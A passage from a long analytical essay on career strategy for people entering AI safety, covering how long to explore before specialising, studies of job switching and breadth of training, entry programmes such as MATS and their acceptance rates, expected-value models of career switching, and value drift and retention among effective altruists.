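compared with *T* if she never runs the test. Testing pays only if 0.2*T* is greater than 0.8, which means a horizon of more than four years. With five years she gains very little (5.2 units against 5), but with forty she gains a lot (47.2 against 40). If her horizon is equally likely to be 2 years or 10, testing wins by 6.4 to 6.

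More generally, if the test takes *d* years and the new path has a probability *p* of yielding *g* units a year, testing pays when

*T* > *d*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(*g* − 1)).

The break-even horizon is proportional to the length of the test, so a three-month test that was just as informative would be worthwhile at any horizon over one year. If the chance of success is 5% instead of 20%, the break-even horizon for a year-long test rises to 19 years, but it falls to 1.9 years if that unlikely success would yield 11 units a year rather than 2. 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* recommends exploring for roughly this reason: people find it hard to predict where they will fit best, and some paths have so much more impact than others that missing one would be a large loss.

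The better someone's current path, the less they should explore. If an untried path has a 1 in 5 chance of yielding 3 units a year, someone whose current path yields 1 unit a year should test it if their horizon is longer than two years, while someone whose current path yields 2 should test it only if their horizon is longer than eight.

If the first test fails, she can try something else. Suppose she has ten years and many untried paths like the one in the original example. She should keep testing until she finds a good one or has only four years left, which allows up to six tests. This gives her a 74% chance of finding a good path and raises her expected output from 10 units to about 13, but there is a 26% chance that all six tests fail and she produces only 4 units. With five years, the first test is barely worthwhile, and she would gain nothing, on average, from a second.

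These results assume that she can return to the known path immediately and that a failed year teaches her nothing. If it took her six months to find a job like her old one, the break-even horizon in the original example would rise from four years to six. If the failed year instead left her with skills worth half a year's output, the horizon would fall to two years. A year as a research assistant could be a good test even for someone who will probably end up in policy, because she would understand the research that policymakers ask about. A year spent on something she could use nowhere else would be harder to justify.

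### Trying several jobs or subjects

In 1919 the economist Sumner Slichter complained that workers improved their position by wasteful trial and error, without knowing what a new job involved or what they could do. Topel and Ward reached a more favourable view from American social security records for 1957 to 1972. They followed 9,919 young white men from the age of 18 and found that two thirds of their new jobs ended within a year. Over their first ten years at work, the men had an average of seven full-time employers, and only about one in twenty stayed with a single employer.

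Topel and Ward took 872 men with longer records and separated the raises the men got within a job from those they got by changing jobs. Changing jobs raised pay by about 10% on average and accounted for about a third of all wage growth in the first ten years. Jobs also lasted longer as the men gained experience. That contradicts the extreme version of the matching model, in which workers know nothing about a new job beforehand.

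The men could have produced the same pattern without learning anything about their own talents. Someone who receives job offers at random and accepts only better ones will see his pay rise with each move, and will move less often over time because fewer offers are better than the job he has. The 10% is also the gain from moves the men chose to make, and someone who quit a job in order to explore might gain much less. About half of the first jobs that ended within a year led to a period without full-time work, and men who had already had eight or more jobs left new ones unusually quickly. Fewer than one in five of their generation went on to college, so their experience is a poor guide for a graduate choosing between research and policy.

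A comparison of British universities is much better evidence about cause. Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, used the fact that English students apply to study a particular subject while they are still at school, whereas Scottish students usually enter a broad faculty and take several subjects for two years before specialising. He assumed that what graduates get from an occupation depends on how well it suits them and on the skills they have built up for it:

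value = *a* × match + *b* × skills.

English graduates lose more specialised skills if they change field, which should discourage them from switching. But they chose their field with less information, so more of them should discover that they chose badly. The model predicts that they will switch more often than Scottish graduates only if a good match matters enough compared with extra skill (*a* is large enough relative to *b*).

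Among 1980 graduates, about 42% of those in Scotland took jobs unrelated to their degrees, and the rate in England was about 6 percentage points higher. Undecided students might deliberately choose Scotland, so Malamud used where people had lived before university to isolate the effect of the system they studied under. He then compared groups that should not show this gap. Welsh students specialise as early as English ones, and he found no significant difference between them. He also found none between English and Scottish postgraduates, who all apply to a specific field.

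This is good evidence that studying several subjects helps people choose, though choosing better at 20 might not make much difference to their careers. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) examined the pay of 1980 graduates. Those who switched field earned less at first, but their pay then grew faster, and most of the gap was no longer statistically significant after six years. Average pay and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two countries. Over a forty-year career, then, an early false start or a delay in specialising seems to do little harm. But six years of catching up is longer than a five-year horizon. Someone who expects transformative AI soon has more to lose from choosing the wrong field and less time to explore before choosing.

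The Scottish advantage also varied by subject. Malamud found no significant difference in switching among people who had studied health, business or education. Medical courses are highly specialised in both countries, and a student who already knows she wants to be a doctor would gain little from a year of economics.

### Breadth and focus among high achievers

Many artists and scientists produce their best work in a single run. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied what 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists did before and during these runs. They measured success by auction prices, audience ratings and citations, respectively. They used software to sort each person's works by style or topic, and measured variety by entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of works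 on topic *i*. They scaled the result so 0 means every work is on the same topic and 1 means each is on a different one.

The chemist John Fenn's score fell from 0.55 before his hot streak to 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the technique that won him a Nobel prize. When people moved from varied to focused work, their chance of starting a hot streak was above the baseline by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. When they explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first, the chance was below the baseline.

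Liu and colleagues describe the effect as modest and their evidence as correlational. Success may well cause the focus, since a chemist who finds an excellent technique has good reason to drop her other projects. The data also cover only people whose careers were long enough to analyse, so they leave out anyone who explored, found nothing and gave up. The people studied were mostly changing topics within a profession they had already entered, so the study is much stronger evidence for trying several research questions before concentrating on one than for trying several professions.

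The topic that scientists eventually pursued was less likely to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had tried. They seem to have compared what they had found rather than simply continuing with the last topic.

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, chess players and composers. World-class athletes had started their main sport later and practised it less than athletes just below them, and had played an average of two other sports for nine years in childhood and adolescence. Nobel-winning scientists had worked in more fields and taken up more outside pursuits than winners of lesser awards. The gap in breadth was about half a standard deviation in sport and science, and somewhat smaller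 in music.

Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them, may become better learners, and may be less likely to burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy. The first explanation is the same idea as Jovanovic's.

But this pattern can appear even if breadth helps nobody. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), objects that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and that the relationship reverses only because the researchers look at the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint that uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics, also concludes that selection alone can make a helpful early habit look harmful.

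Suppose, for example, that 1,000 children specialise early and 1,000 do not. Of the specialists, 100 reach at least national level, and 10 of those become world-class. Of the generalists, 20 reach at least national level, and 4 of those become world-class. Among these 120 elite performers, generalists look better, because 20% of them are world-class compared with 10% of the specialists. But a child who specialises early has a 1% chance of becoming world-class, compared with 0.4% for one who doesn't. A researcher who studied only the elite performers would recommend the worse option.

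Güllich and colleagues considered two statistical explanations, regression to the mean and the narrow range of ability within an elite. They rejected both, arguing that neither would turn a positive relationship into a negative one. The example suggests that selection could still have caused their results. Finding out whether it did would take studies that follow everyone who starts, including those who drop out.

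Their review also contains the best evidence here for focusing early. Among young people and adults below the very top, those who did more specialised practice performed better. Practising other disciplines was associated with worse performance in the main one for young people, while the association was negligible for these adults. Athletes who reached international junior championships had about 49 times the odds of reaching senior ones as everyone else in their sport. Most senior internationals had still not been junior internationals, but only because so few people are.

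The student needs to be good enough to get hired, so the evidence on people below the top fits her situation better. It suggests that once she has chosen a kind of work, she should practise that work. If a few exceptional people do most of the good in AI safety, the findings about world-class performers become more relevant, but they are also the most exposed to the selection problem.

### Ranking the tests

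The student can learn a lot about a path before she takes a job in it. These are the main ways, from least to most demanding, with rough guesses at what each requires.

| Test | Cost | What she can learn | What she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A few evenings | Whether the questions hold her interest | Whether she can do the work |
| Conversations | An hour each | What people do all day and what they dislike about it | Whether she would react as they did |
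| Weekend project | 10–20 hours | Whether she can get started alone and wants to continue | How she copes with long projects and colleagues |
| Short course | 40–80 hours | How quickly she learns compared with others | How she does without set exercises |
| Internship | 2–3 months | What the daily work is like and what a supervisor thinks of her | How she handles slow projects and responsibility |
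| Junior job | A year or more | How she performs under ordinary conditions | Whether senior work would suit her |

A quick test is worth taking first even if it is unreliable. In the earlier example, the path has a 20% chance of being good. Suppose a weekend project discourages half of the students who wouldn't do well on that path and none of those who would. A student who still wants to continue afterward has a 1 in 3 chance of success, up from 1 in 5, and the year-long test is now worth taking at any horizon over two years instead of four. The project discourages 40% of students and saves each of them a year.

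A weekend trial also puts off some people who would have done well. A beginner can spend most of it failing to install the software, which teaches her little about whether she would enjoy running experiments. She can reduce this error by trying two or three different projects and asking someone experienced to comment on the results. She should give more weight to how much she improves between the first project and the last than to how good the first one was. She should also compare herself with people who have had a similar amount of practice, since almost any beginner looks unpromising next to someone with five years' experience.

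Sophie Rose, whose story appears in 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide*, followed a similar progression. She was training to be a doctor in Australia when she heard a podcast about the risk of a global pandemic. She then talked to an adviser at 80,000 Hours before starting a master's degree in epidemiology. When COVID-19 arrived, she co-founded 1DaySooner, a nonprofit that signed up 30,000 volunteers for trials in which researchers deliberately infect people to test vaccines faster. 80,000 Hours chose her as a success story, so her case doesn't show how often this approach works. It also illustrates a limit of testing, because she could check in advance whether she liked the subject, but not whether she would be good at founding an organisation during a pandemic.

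Most students can do the first four tests during their degree and an internship over the summer, so they give up much less than someone who has to leave a job. Students learn about the work from these tests, but not about their chances of getting it. They can find that out by applying.

The student can stop testing when no plausible result would change her choice. If she would take a research assistantship whether or not she enjoyed one more course, she can skip the course.

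### The dispute over personal fit

80,000 Hours treats a career's impact as the product of four factors: how pressing the problem is, how effective the solution is, how much money or influence the person can direct towards it, and how well the work fits them. Because the factors multiply, a large advantage in fit can make up for working on a less pressing problem. Someone who would be three times as productive on a problem half as pressing would do 1.5 times as much good there, with the other two factors equal.

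The guide's usual schedule is to explore from age 18 to 24, build career capital until 35, and use it from 36. A 20-year-old who followed this today would reach the last stage in 2042, four years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. 80,000 Hours says that the stages overlap, but someone who expects transformative AI soon would have to overlap them a great deal.

How much exploring she needs depends partly on whether anyone can predict fit. Athletes who reach an international championship as juniors are far more likely than others to compete internationally as adults, yet 82% of them never do. Early results are therefore useful but leave a lot of uncertainty. Prediction is probably harder in AI policy, which has no equivalent of junior championships and where people disagree about what good work looks like.

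For ordinary professions, Güllich and colleagues compared early test scores with later pay. They report that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for pay are 99% different people. This figure exaggerates how poorly the scores predicted pay, because the second group is five times as large as the first. Even if every gifted child had become a top earner, the two groups would still have been 80% different by this measure.

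People learn at different speeds, though the first-year student who doubted the emphasis on fit may be right that they can learn most skills. Suppose one person needs six months to become useful at machine learning research and another needs two years, after which they are equally good. The faster learner does 4% more work over forty years (39.5 years against 38), but 50% more over five (4.5 against 3). The shorter the timeline, the more a person loses by choosing something she learns slowly.

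The commenter who put interest ahead of strategy was also judging from a selected group, the most impressive people they had known. People who were just as absorbed in their subject but achieved little would have been less memorable. Interest could still plausibly help, because someone who enjoys the work will practise without being made to. But people often come to enjoy things as they get better at them, so mild boredom in the first week is weak evidence against a path.

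Interest and strategy conflict less if the student uses them at different stages. She can use expected value to list paths that would matter if they went well, then choose among them based on her interest and early results. She needs to be interested in the work itself, which the importance of the problem doesn't guarantee. Someone who thinks constantly about the risks of AI may still hate spending three days finding out why an experiment crashed.

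## Entry programmes, competition and failed attempts

A student who has tested her fit may know that she enjoys research and learns it quickly, but she still has to persuade someone to employ her. In AI safety, that often means first getting into an *entry programme*, which is a course, fellowship or residency that brings newcomers into the field.

### Routes and competition

Newcomers who want to do technical research can follow a fairly standard sequence. They take one of BlueDot's introductory courses, learn research engineering at ARENA, do a part-time remote project with a mentor through SPAR, and then apply to a full-time fellowship such as MATS before looking for a junior research job. Many skip some of these steps. ERA, in Cambridge, and Anthropic's fellows programme also offer supervised research. People interested in policy more often apply to GovAI or the Horizon Fellowship, which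 Rashida Polk used to move from nursing to congressional work.

MATS publishes the most detail about its applicants. Its *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest programme so far. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for that round and about 120 received offers (roughly 1 in 18). The four previous rounds attracted between 878 and 1,454 applicants. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold over three years and that MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS's own table shows a rise of only 87% between the first and last of the five rounds it covers, so most of the reported growth either came earlier or reflects a different way of counting.

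The summer selection favoured career capital specific to the field much more than the flexible kind. An AI model removed applicants who clearly fell short. On the experimental research track, AI models then scored the rest, weighting research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if someone's experience was far from the projects they wanted. A physicist with a research score of 90, say, would drop to 54, below a less accomplished applicant who scored 60 for work directly on AI safety. Mentors then ranked the remaining applicants, who numbered about 600.

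MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on December 17. It offers fellows $19,200 for about twelve weeks, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. Its seven tracks now include policy, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The first stage of the application takes a few hours, and the coding test takes another three to five for applicants who reach it. MATS now runs three rounds a year and encourages people to try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people in the summer 2026 pool, about 26%, had applied before.

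According to the spring 2026 overview of hiring in the field, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places empty. Applying to several programmes helps, but probably less than it would if the outcomes were independent. Ten independent applications, each with a 5% chance of success, would give an applicant a 40% chance of at least one offer. But if one applicant in ten has a 50% chance at every programme and the others have none, the average chance per application is still 5%, and ten applications give a randomly chosen applicant only a 10% chance of an offer.

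### What the alumni figures measure

Most people who get into the selective programmes seem to do well. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) collects similar claims from other programmes. LASR Labs reports 90%, and the Talos Fellowship 70% (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or say how many people it asked.

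These programmes choose people who were already likely to succeed. To measure a programme's effect, we would need to know how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, and whether employers would have filled the same jobs with equally good people. Suppose that 75 of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 60 of them would have done so without the programme, so the programme brought in 15 people. If each took a job that would otherwise have gone to someone 80% as good, the field gains the equivalent of three full-time workers, plus whatever the displaced applicants do instead.

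Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked 17 programmes, including all those named above except GovAI. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a large grant, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had needed an assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but not published the results. Funders may therefore know more about the programmes' impact than applicants do.

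The organisers of a 2022 course on AI alignment made one of the few numerical estimates of what alumni would otherwise have done. They found 123 graduates, 37% of the cohort, working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start. From survey answers and the graduates' original career plans, they estimated that 20 of the 123 would not be in the field without the course. They believed they had helped the other 85 newcomers find good opportunities sooner or do better in them. The number of graduates working in the field is thus about six times the number the course is estimated to have brought into it, and that estimate depends on self-reports.

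MATS also relies on its alumni's accounts. In a survey from about two years ago, to which 46% of alumni responded, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen would have entered alignment research anyway. That is possible, but being willing to work unpaid for a summer does not secure a job offer, and MATS gives fellows a mentor whom most of them could not have found alone. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, the most common answers to what had helped were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30). People who were doing well were more likely to respond, so these answers are better evidence of how the programme helps than of how much it helps.

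Kidd argues that MATS exists mainly to get strong people into the field quickly, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. If the strongest applicants had anything better to do, he says, they would be doing it. In the example above, bringing the other 60 alumni into the field six months early would add 30 years of work, while the 15 extra people would add 75 years over a five-year horizon. Speed is a benefit, especially if timelines are short, but a fellow who gets a job six months early may be taking it from someone else for that time.

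Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a large difference in how many work full-time on AI safety 18 months later would probably be due to the programme. Programmes already have the application scores, and most of the outcomes are public. But cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their records, and they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

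A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good raised a better objection. ML4Good runs its courses mostly for the three best participants out of fifteen, because it expects them to have more impact than the other twelve combined, and a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. A funder could then use the comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether to close the programme. The comparison would also answer the student's question if she is a borderline applicant, as most successful applicants to such selective programmes probably are. ML4Good published its own impact assessment the day before replying, and said it would try to follow a comparison group from its next cohort.

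### Alice's six months

Applicants have to judge for themselves whether trying is worthwhile. In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay (2025) works through this decision for Alice, a fictional software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to live for six months without work and would spend that time applying for jobs at AI safety organisations.

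Let *c* be the cost of a year of searching, including lost pay and slower career progress. She sends *n* applications a year, each with a chance *p* of success, so she gets an average of *np* offers a year. The new job would be worth *G* more to her each year than the old one, with pay, donations and impact all converted into dollars. She discounts the future at a rate *ρ*, which MacKinlay suggests approximating from her time horizon. An offer is worth *G*/*ρ*. If *ρ* is 1 divided by the horizon, a three-year horizon gives a rate of one third, and an offer is worth three years' gains.

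While she searches, Alice gains *npG*/*ρ* a year on average and loses *c*. The two are equal when

break-even *p* = *cρ* / (*nG*).

The appendix to MacKinlay's post gets the same answer by adding up the discounted gains and costs over the whole search. If she gives up after *L* years, the expected value of the attempt is

(*npG*/*ρ* − *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*ρ* + *np*)*L*)) / (*ρ* + *np*).

Everything after the multiplication sign is positive, so the attempt is worthwhile exactly when the first bracket is positive. That bracket does not contain *L*, so with more savings Alice could search for longer, but she would need the same chance of success per application for the attempt to be worthwhile.

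Six months without work costs her $25,000, so *c* is $50,000 a year. On MacKinlay's figures, *cρ*/*n* is $690, so each application must bring an average gain of at least $690 a year. Two applications a month and a three-year horizon would give roughly that number. The new job must also make up for $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations. The table shows the implications for different values of the job's impact. These values and the assumption of twelve applications in six months are illustrative.

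| Value of the job's impact per year | Gain after the $78,000 loss | Break-even chance per application | Chance of an offer in six months at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $2,000 | 35% | 98% |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | 5.8% | 50% |
| $100,000 | $22,000 | 3.1% | 31% |
| $150,000 | $72,000 | 1.0% | 11% |

If Alice values the impact at $150,000, she can reasonably make an attempt that will fail nearly nine times in ten. Advice to make such moves could therefore be good even if most people who follow it fail. But the result is extremely sensitive to the value placed on the impact, which nobody knows well. Raising that value from $90,000 to $100,000 almost halves the break-even chance, and few people could estimate to within 10% the value of work they have never done. Shorter timelines raise the hurdle, because the new job has fewer years to make up for the cost of the search. The hurdle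 is $690 with a three-year horizon, but would be about $210 with a ten-year one.

The model also assumes that applications are independent, as MacKinlay acknowledges. But an engineer whose experience doesn't suit one safety team probably doesn't suit the next, so each rejection is evidence that her chances are lower than she thought. Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to have an 8% chance per application or no chance at all. Her average chance is 4%, above the 3.1% she needs if she values the impact at $100,000, so she should start applying. After six rejections, her estimate has fallen to 3.0% and she should stop, with half her savings left. Runway does matter in this version, because someone who decides beforehand to spend all of it will keep applying for too long.

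If the attempt fails, Alice has also spent $25,000 that she could have given to an AI safety organisation. MacKinlay thinks that in many versions of the model, someone in her position who cares mainly about solving the problem should donate the money instead.

### How many people should try

If Alice gets the new job, another applicant does not, so her counterfactual impact is only the difference between what the two of them would achieve in it. So far she has counted everything she would achieve. MacKinlay extends the model to a whole field with a fixed number of jobs, in which employers always pick the best applicants and no applicant knows in advance how good she is. Each additional applicant may be better than the worst person hired, but also adds one more failed attempt.

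The number of people who should try therefore depends on how unequal their abilities are. In a *light-tailed* distribution, people far above the average are very rare, whereas in a *heavy-tailed* one, a few are many times better than almost everyone else. MacKinlay uses the exponential distribution for the first case and the Fréchet distribution for the second. The table shows what happens when the pool quadruples in these two cases and in a third, where ability is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum.

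| If the pool grows fourfold | Ability spread evenly between limits | Light tail (exponential) | Heavy tail (Fréchet, shape 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant's chance of a job | a quarter | a quarter | a quarter |
| Her counterfactual impact if hired | a quarter | unchanged | doubled |
| The value of one more applicant | a sixteenth | a quarter | halved |

If applicants' impact is exponentially distributed, a larger pool improves the typical hire and the person they displace by the same amount, so the gap between them stays equal to the average applicant's impact. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the gap grows with the pool, because getting a job against more competition is a sign that the hire may be one of the few exceptional people. If there is a limit to how good anyone can be, the best applicants become more alike as the pool grows, and it hardly matters which of them is hired.

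Suppose a field has 100 jobs a year, the average applicant would do $50,000 of good a year in one, and each hire's work counts for three years. A failed attempt costs the field $9,000, which is what someone like Alice would otherwise have donated in six months. If the value of applicants' work follows an exponential distribution, the best number of applicants is about 1,700. If it follows the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, with the same average, the best number is about 8,800. So knowing that there are seventeen applicants for every job isn't enough to decide whether to discourage another.

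Nobody has measured how impact is distributed among people working on AI safety. ML4Good assumes something like a heavy tail when it bets on its three best participants. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a few people matter enormously and experienced judges can't identify them early, that is an argument for letting many people try.

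MacKinlay suspects that too many people are already trying to enter the field. In one example, Alice will keep applying as long as each application is worth at least $690 to her. But the field loses $18,000 a year in donations while she searches, so she will continue after her search has stopped being good for the field. In one heavy-tailed case, the best applicant pool would have about 30,000 people, but more than 400,000 would find it worth entering.

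The comparison is flawed because the $690 is for one application and the $18,000 is for one applicant. The derivation treats the chance that a single application succeeds as the chance of getting any job, so someone who applies twelve times is hired far too often for the number of jobs available. Over the same six months, the search costs Alice $25,000 and the field only $9,000. If she counts only her counterfactual impact and values it as highly as her own money, she will give up sooner than is best for the field.

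The field could still attract too many people if applicants ignore displacement and credit themselves with everything they achieve in the job, or if each application takes up much of mentors' and hiring managers' time, which the model leaves out. MacKinlay's practical complaint still holds despite the error. Nobody can calculate their chances when employers don't publish their acceptance rates, and organisations that encourage applications don't bear the consequences when those applications fail. MacKinlay wants employers to publish how many people pass each stage and to tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked.

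### Failure early in a career

MacKinlay considers the problem acute for mid-career professionals and milder for people starting out, who give up less. If the student's living costs and lost pay were $20,000 a year instead of Alice's $50,000, and everything else stayed the same, her break-even chance would fall from 3.1% to about 1.3%. She probably wouldn't have been donating much, so the field would lose little if she failed. She can also apply to programmes while still enrolled, when applying takes a few evenings, and if she gets into one that pays a stipend, she may not need savings.

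These are good reasons for a student to apply early and often, but weaker reasons for her to spend a year doing nothing else. Her chance per application may be well below Alice's, since she has less to show. She would also have to cover a year of living expenses, and might give up a job that would have taught her something.

Failed attempts leave few records because programmes do not track the people they reject. About 2,090 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and got no offer, and nobody has published what they did next. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, one of the few first-hand accounts, describes the unsuccessful attempt of a software developer who had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and some coaching from 80,000 Hours. The developer tells readers to look for a survey of many people who have tried rather than rely on one story.

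Another person quit their job in 2017 and taught themselves machine learning, roughly following a curriculum that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had outlined on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They had checked the plan with several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours. After a year, they had applied to OpenAI and a few other organisations, received no offers, and burned out. Around the same time, Daniel Ziegler, whose plan looked similar, got into OpenAI after six weeks of study. His strong research background and having a housemate to study with may explain the difference, or he may have been luckier.

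MacKinlay recommends applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one, and treating a grant for changing careers as a test. Winning the grant lowers the person's costs and is evidence that an informed stranger thinks the plan could work. MacKinlay says that someone turned down by a major funder shouldn't quit their job. A single refusal is weaker evidence than that advice suggests, because the main funder says it is very short of grantmakers, but several refusals from funders and employers should change a person's mind about the plan.

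### Shortages that beginners might fill

Competition varies much more between roles than the programmes' acceptance rates suggest. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate from the spring 2026 overview that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows during the year. According to the April 2026 announcement of a new residency for generalists, about 300 people were finishing programmes for other kinds of work. The announcement also reported that advertisements for research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while those for other jobs often attract zero to five, even when hundreds apply. People in short supply include programme managers, recruiters, founders, chiefs of staff, and communications staff who can explain research and policy.

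Scarcity on this scale changes Alice's calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that she has a 1 in 2 chance of meeting the requirements for a research job, which 30 people meet, and a 1 in 10 chance of meeting those for an operations job, which three people meet. If employers choose at random among the qualified, she has a 1 in 60 chance of getting the research job and a 1 in 30 chance of getting the operations job. She would also displace less by taking the operations job. A research team that can't hire her will hire someone almost as good, but a small nonprofit that can't find an operations manager may go without one for months, leaving its researchers to do the paperwork.

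It is harder to say whether she could meet the requirements. According to the overview, the most acute shortage in operations is of senior people, such as a head of operations who can help an organisation grow. A new graduate lacks the years of management experience such a role needs, however few people apply. Employers want both experience and a strong commitment to the mission, but applicants usually have only one of these. In interviews with eight AI safety organisations, the shortage of generalists varied with the organisation's stage of development, the role, and how far it relied on referrals, and personal connections dominated hiring.

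Research is also short of senior people, as MATS found in its interviews. These include research managers, who keep projects on schedule and help researchers develop. According to the overview, they needn't be great researchers themselves. That makes the job a plausible second step for someone with a few years' experience of research, or of managing people elsewhere, but not a first job for most students.

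Beginners have better prospects in fieldbuilding and grantmaking. According to the overview, grantmaking posts often go to quite junior people with little professional experience, which may or may not be a good thing. The organisers of the generalist residency think that motivated juniors can learn this kind of work fairly quickly, but have nowhere to prove themselves because employers won't give an important job to someone untested. The organisers were recruiting for a programme meant to solve this problem, so they had a reason to stress it. But they planned to give each resident a budget and about three months to run a real project, such as a conference or a grants scheme, which should show employers more than a certificate would.

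80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* goes further and ranks the work among the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. It says many people have left promising careers in research or policy and done more good as fieldbuilders. 80,000 Hours is a fieldbuilding organisation, so it is judging its own profession. Training people to bring in more people is also somewhat circular if the field can't employ the juniors it already has. A fieldbuilder who recruits experienced managers, or helps start an organisation that hires, would avoid this problem.

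The best-placed students may be those who already run an AI safety group at their university. They have experience of organising and some of the context and contacts that employers want. According to the overview, most of them still intend to become researchers, partly because they study computer science and technical jobs pay better. Some would probably be excellent researchers, but others may be competing with thousands of people for research jobs because the field's programmes have made that path by far the easiest to find.

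No public data show how many vacancies go unfilled because nobody suitable applied, and how many because the organisation had no time to train anyone. Thomas-Walters suggests looking at how long jobs stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and what hiring managers say went wrong. A student can ask an organisation that has advertised the same operations job twice what the last applicants lacked. She could gain familiarity with the field within a year or so, but if they lacked a decade of running organisations, she would do better to look for a different job or start somewhere that will let her manage people early.

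## Drifting aims and harmful work during preparation

Someone who takes a job outside the field to learn management or programming usually intends to come back. If she stops wanting to return, her training does nothing for the problem she originally meant to work on. The job may also make that problem worse while she is learning, for instance if she learns machine learning by helping a company build more powerful AI. The break-even rule doesn't account for either possibility.

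### Why people don't come back

Suppose the student takes the software job planning to stay two years and is still there after ten. She may have stopped caring about AI risk, mostly because nobody around her cared about it. This is *value drift*, a lasting change in a person's aims. She may instead have followed the evidence and concluded that engineered pandemics are a bigger threat, in which case leaving AI was probably an improvement. Or she may care as much as ever but have a mortgage, a young child and a salary that no nonprofit will match, and in that case savings would help her more than encouragement.

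Drift can feel like a change of mind. An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends among the researchers and ends up calling AI risk overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. A commenter on an online forum knew a person who disliked advertising, came to see it more favourably after joining Google, and less favourably again after leaving, although their reasons had not changed either time. The student could ask what she has learned since she started, and whether it would have persuaded her then.

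Other people can also see drift where there is none. One mother in the effective altruism community wrote that after she had a baby, people assumed she no longer cared about having an impact, though nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She suspected that she had missed opportunities shared by word of mouth. If so, assuming that someone has lost interest can make them more likely to leave, because they hear about fewer opportunities.

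### How many people leave

The available figures cover effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety, and they depend heavily on what counts as staying.

| People followed | What counted as staying | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 38 contacts of one member | Giving or working at about the same level | 45% after five years |
| 69 people at a 2014 retreat | Doing at least as much as someone who gives 10% of their income | 86% after six years |
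| The 24 speakers at that retreat | The same | 96% after six years |
| About 1,500 people who took the 2014 EA Survey | No individual tracking: 885 people in the 2018 survey had joined by 2014 | About 60% after four years |
| 129 people working for effective altruist organisations in 2020 | Using the movement's main events, forum, courses or funds, or answering its survey | 70% after a year |
| The same 129 people | The same, or a manual check that found them still involved | 95% after a year |

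The most alarming row comes from a member who checked, around 2018, whether the people they had met in their first year in the movement were still contributing as much. Of the 16 who had been giving about half their income or an equivalent effort, nine still were. Of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth, eight still were. But most of the seven who left the higher level had moved to the lower one, so only about two of the 16 had stopped altogether.

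Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, obtained the 60% by comparing how many people took an early survey with how many in a later one said they had joined by then. This overstates retention because the later count includes people who skipped the first survey. When Wildeford matched email addresses instead, only 15% of the people who gave one in 2015 reappeared in 2018, partly because people change addresses. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021), an analysis for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of the movement's events, shows how large matching errors can be. Automatic matching suggested that 39 of the 129 staff had left within a year, but when the analyst looked them up by hand, only six seemed to have done so.

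Todd combined several of these samples in 2020, giving most weight to the retreat speakers, a very small sample of unusually committed people. *Retention in EA*, a comparison with other movements, lists his estimates of how many people drop out within five years: 10% of highly engaged members with close social ties to the community, 20% of the 2,000 most engaged, 30% of enthusiasts without such ties, and 40% of people who have pledged a tenth of their income but do little else. It also puts five-year drop-out at about 54% for committed teenagers in Southern Baptist megachurches and 53–77% for vegetarians. These figures are rough, but they don't suggest that effective altruists drop out unusually often.

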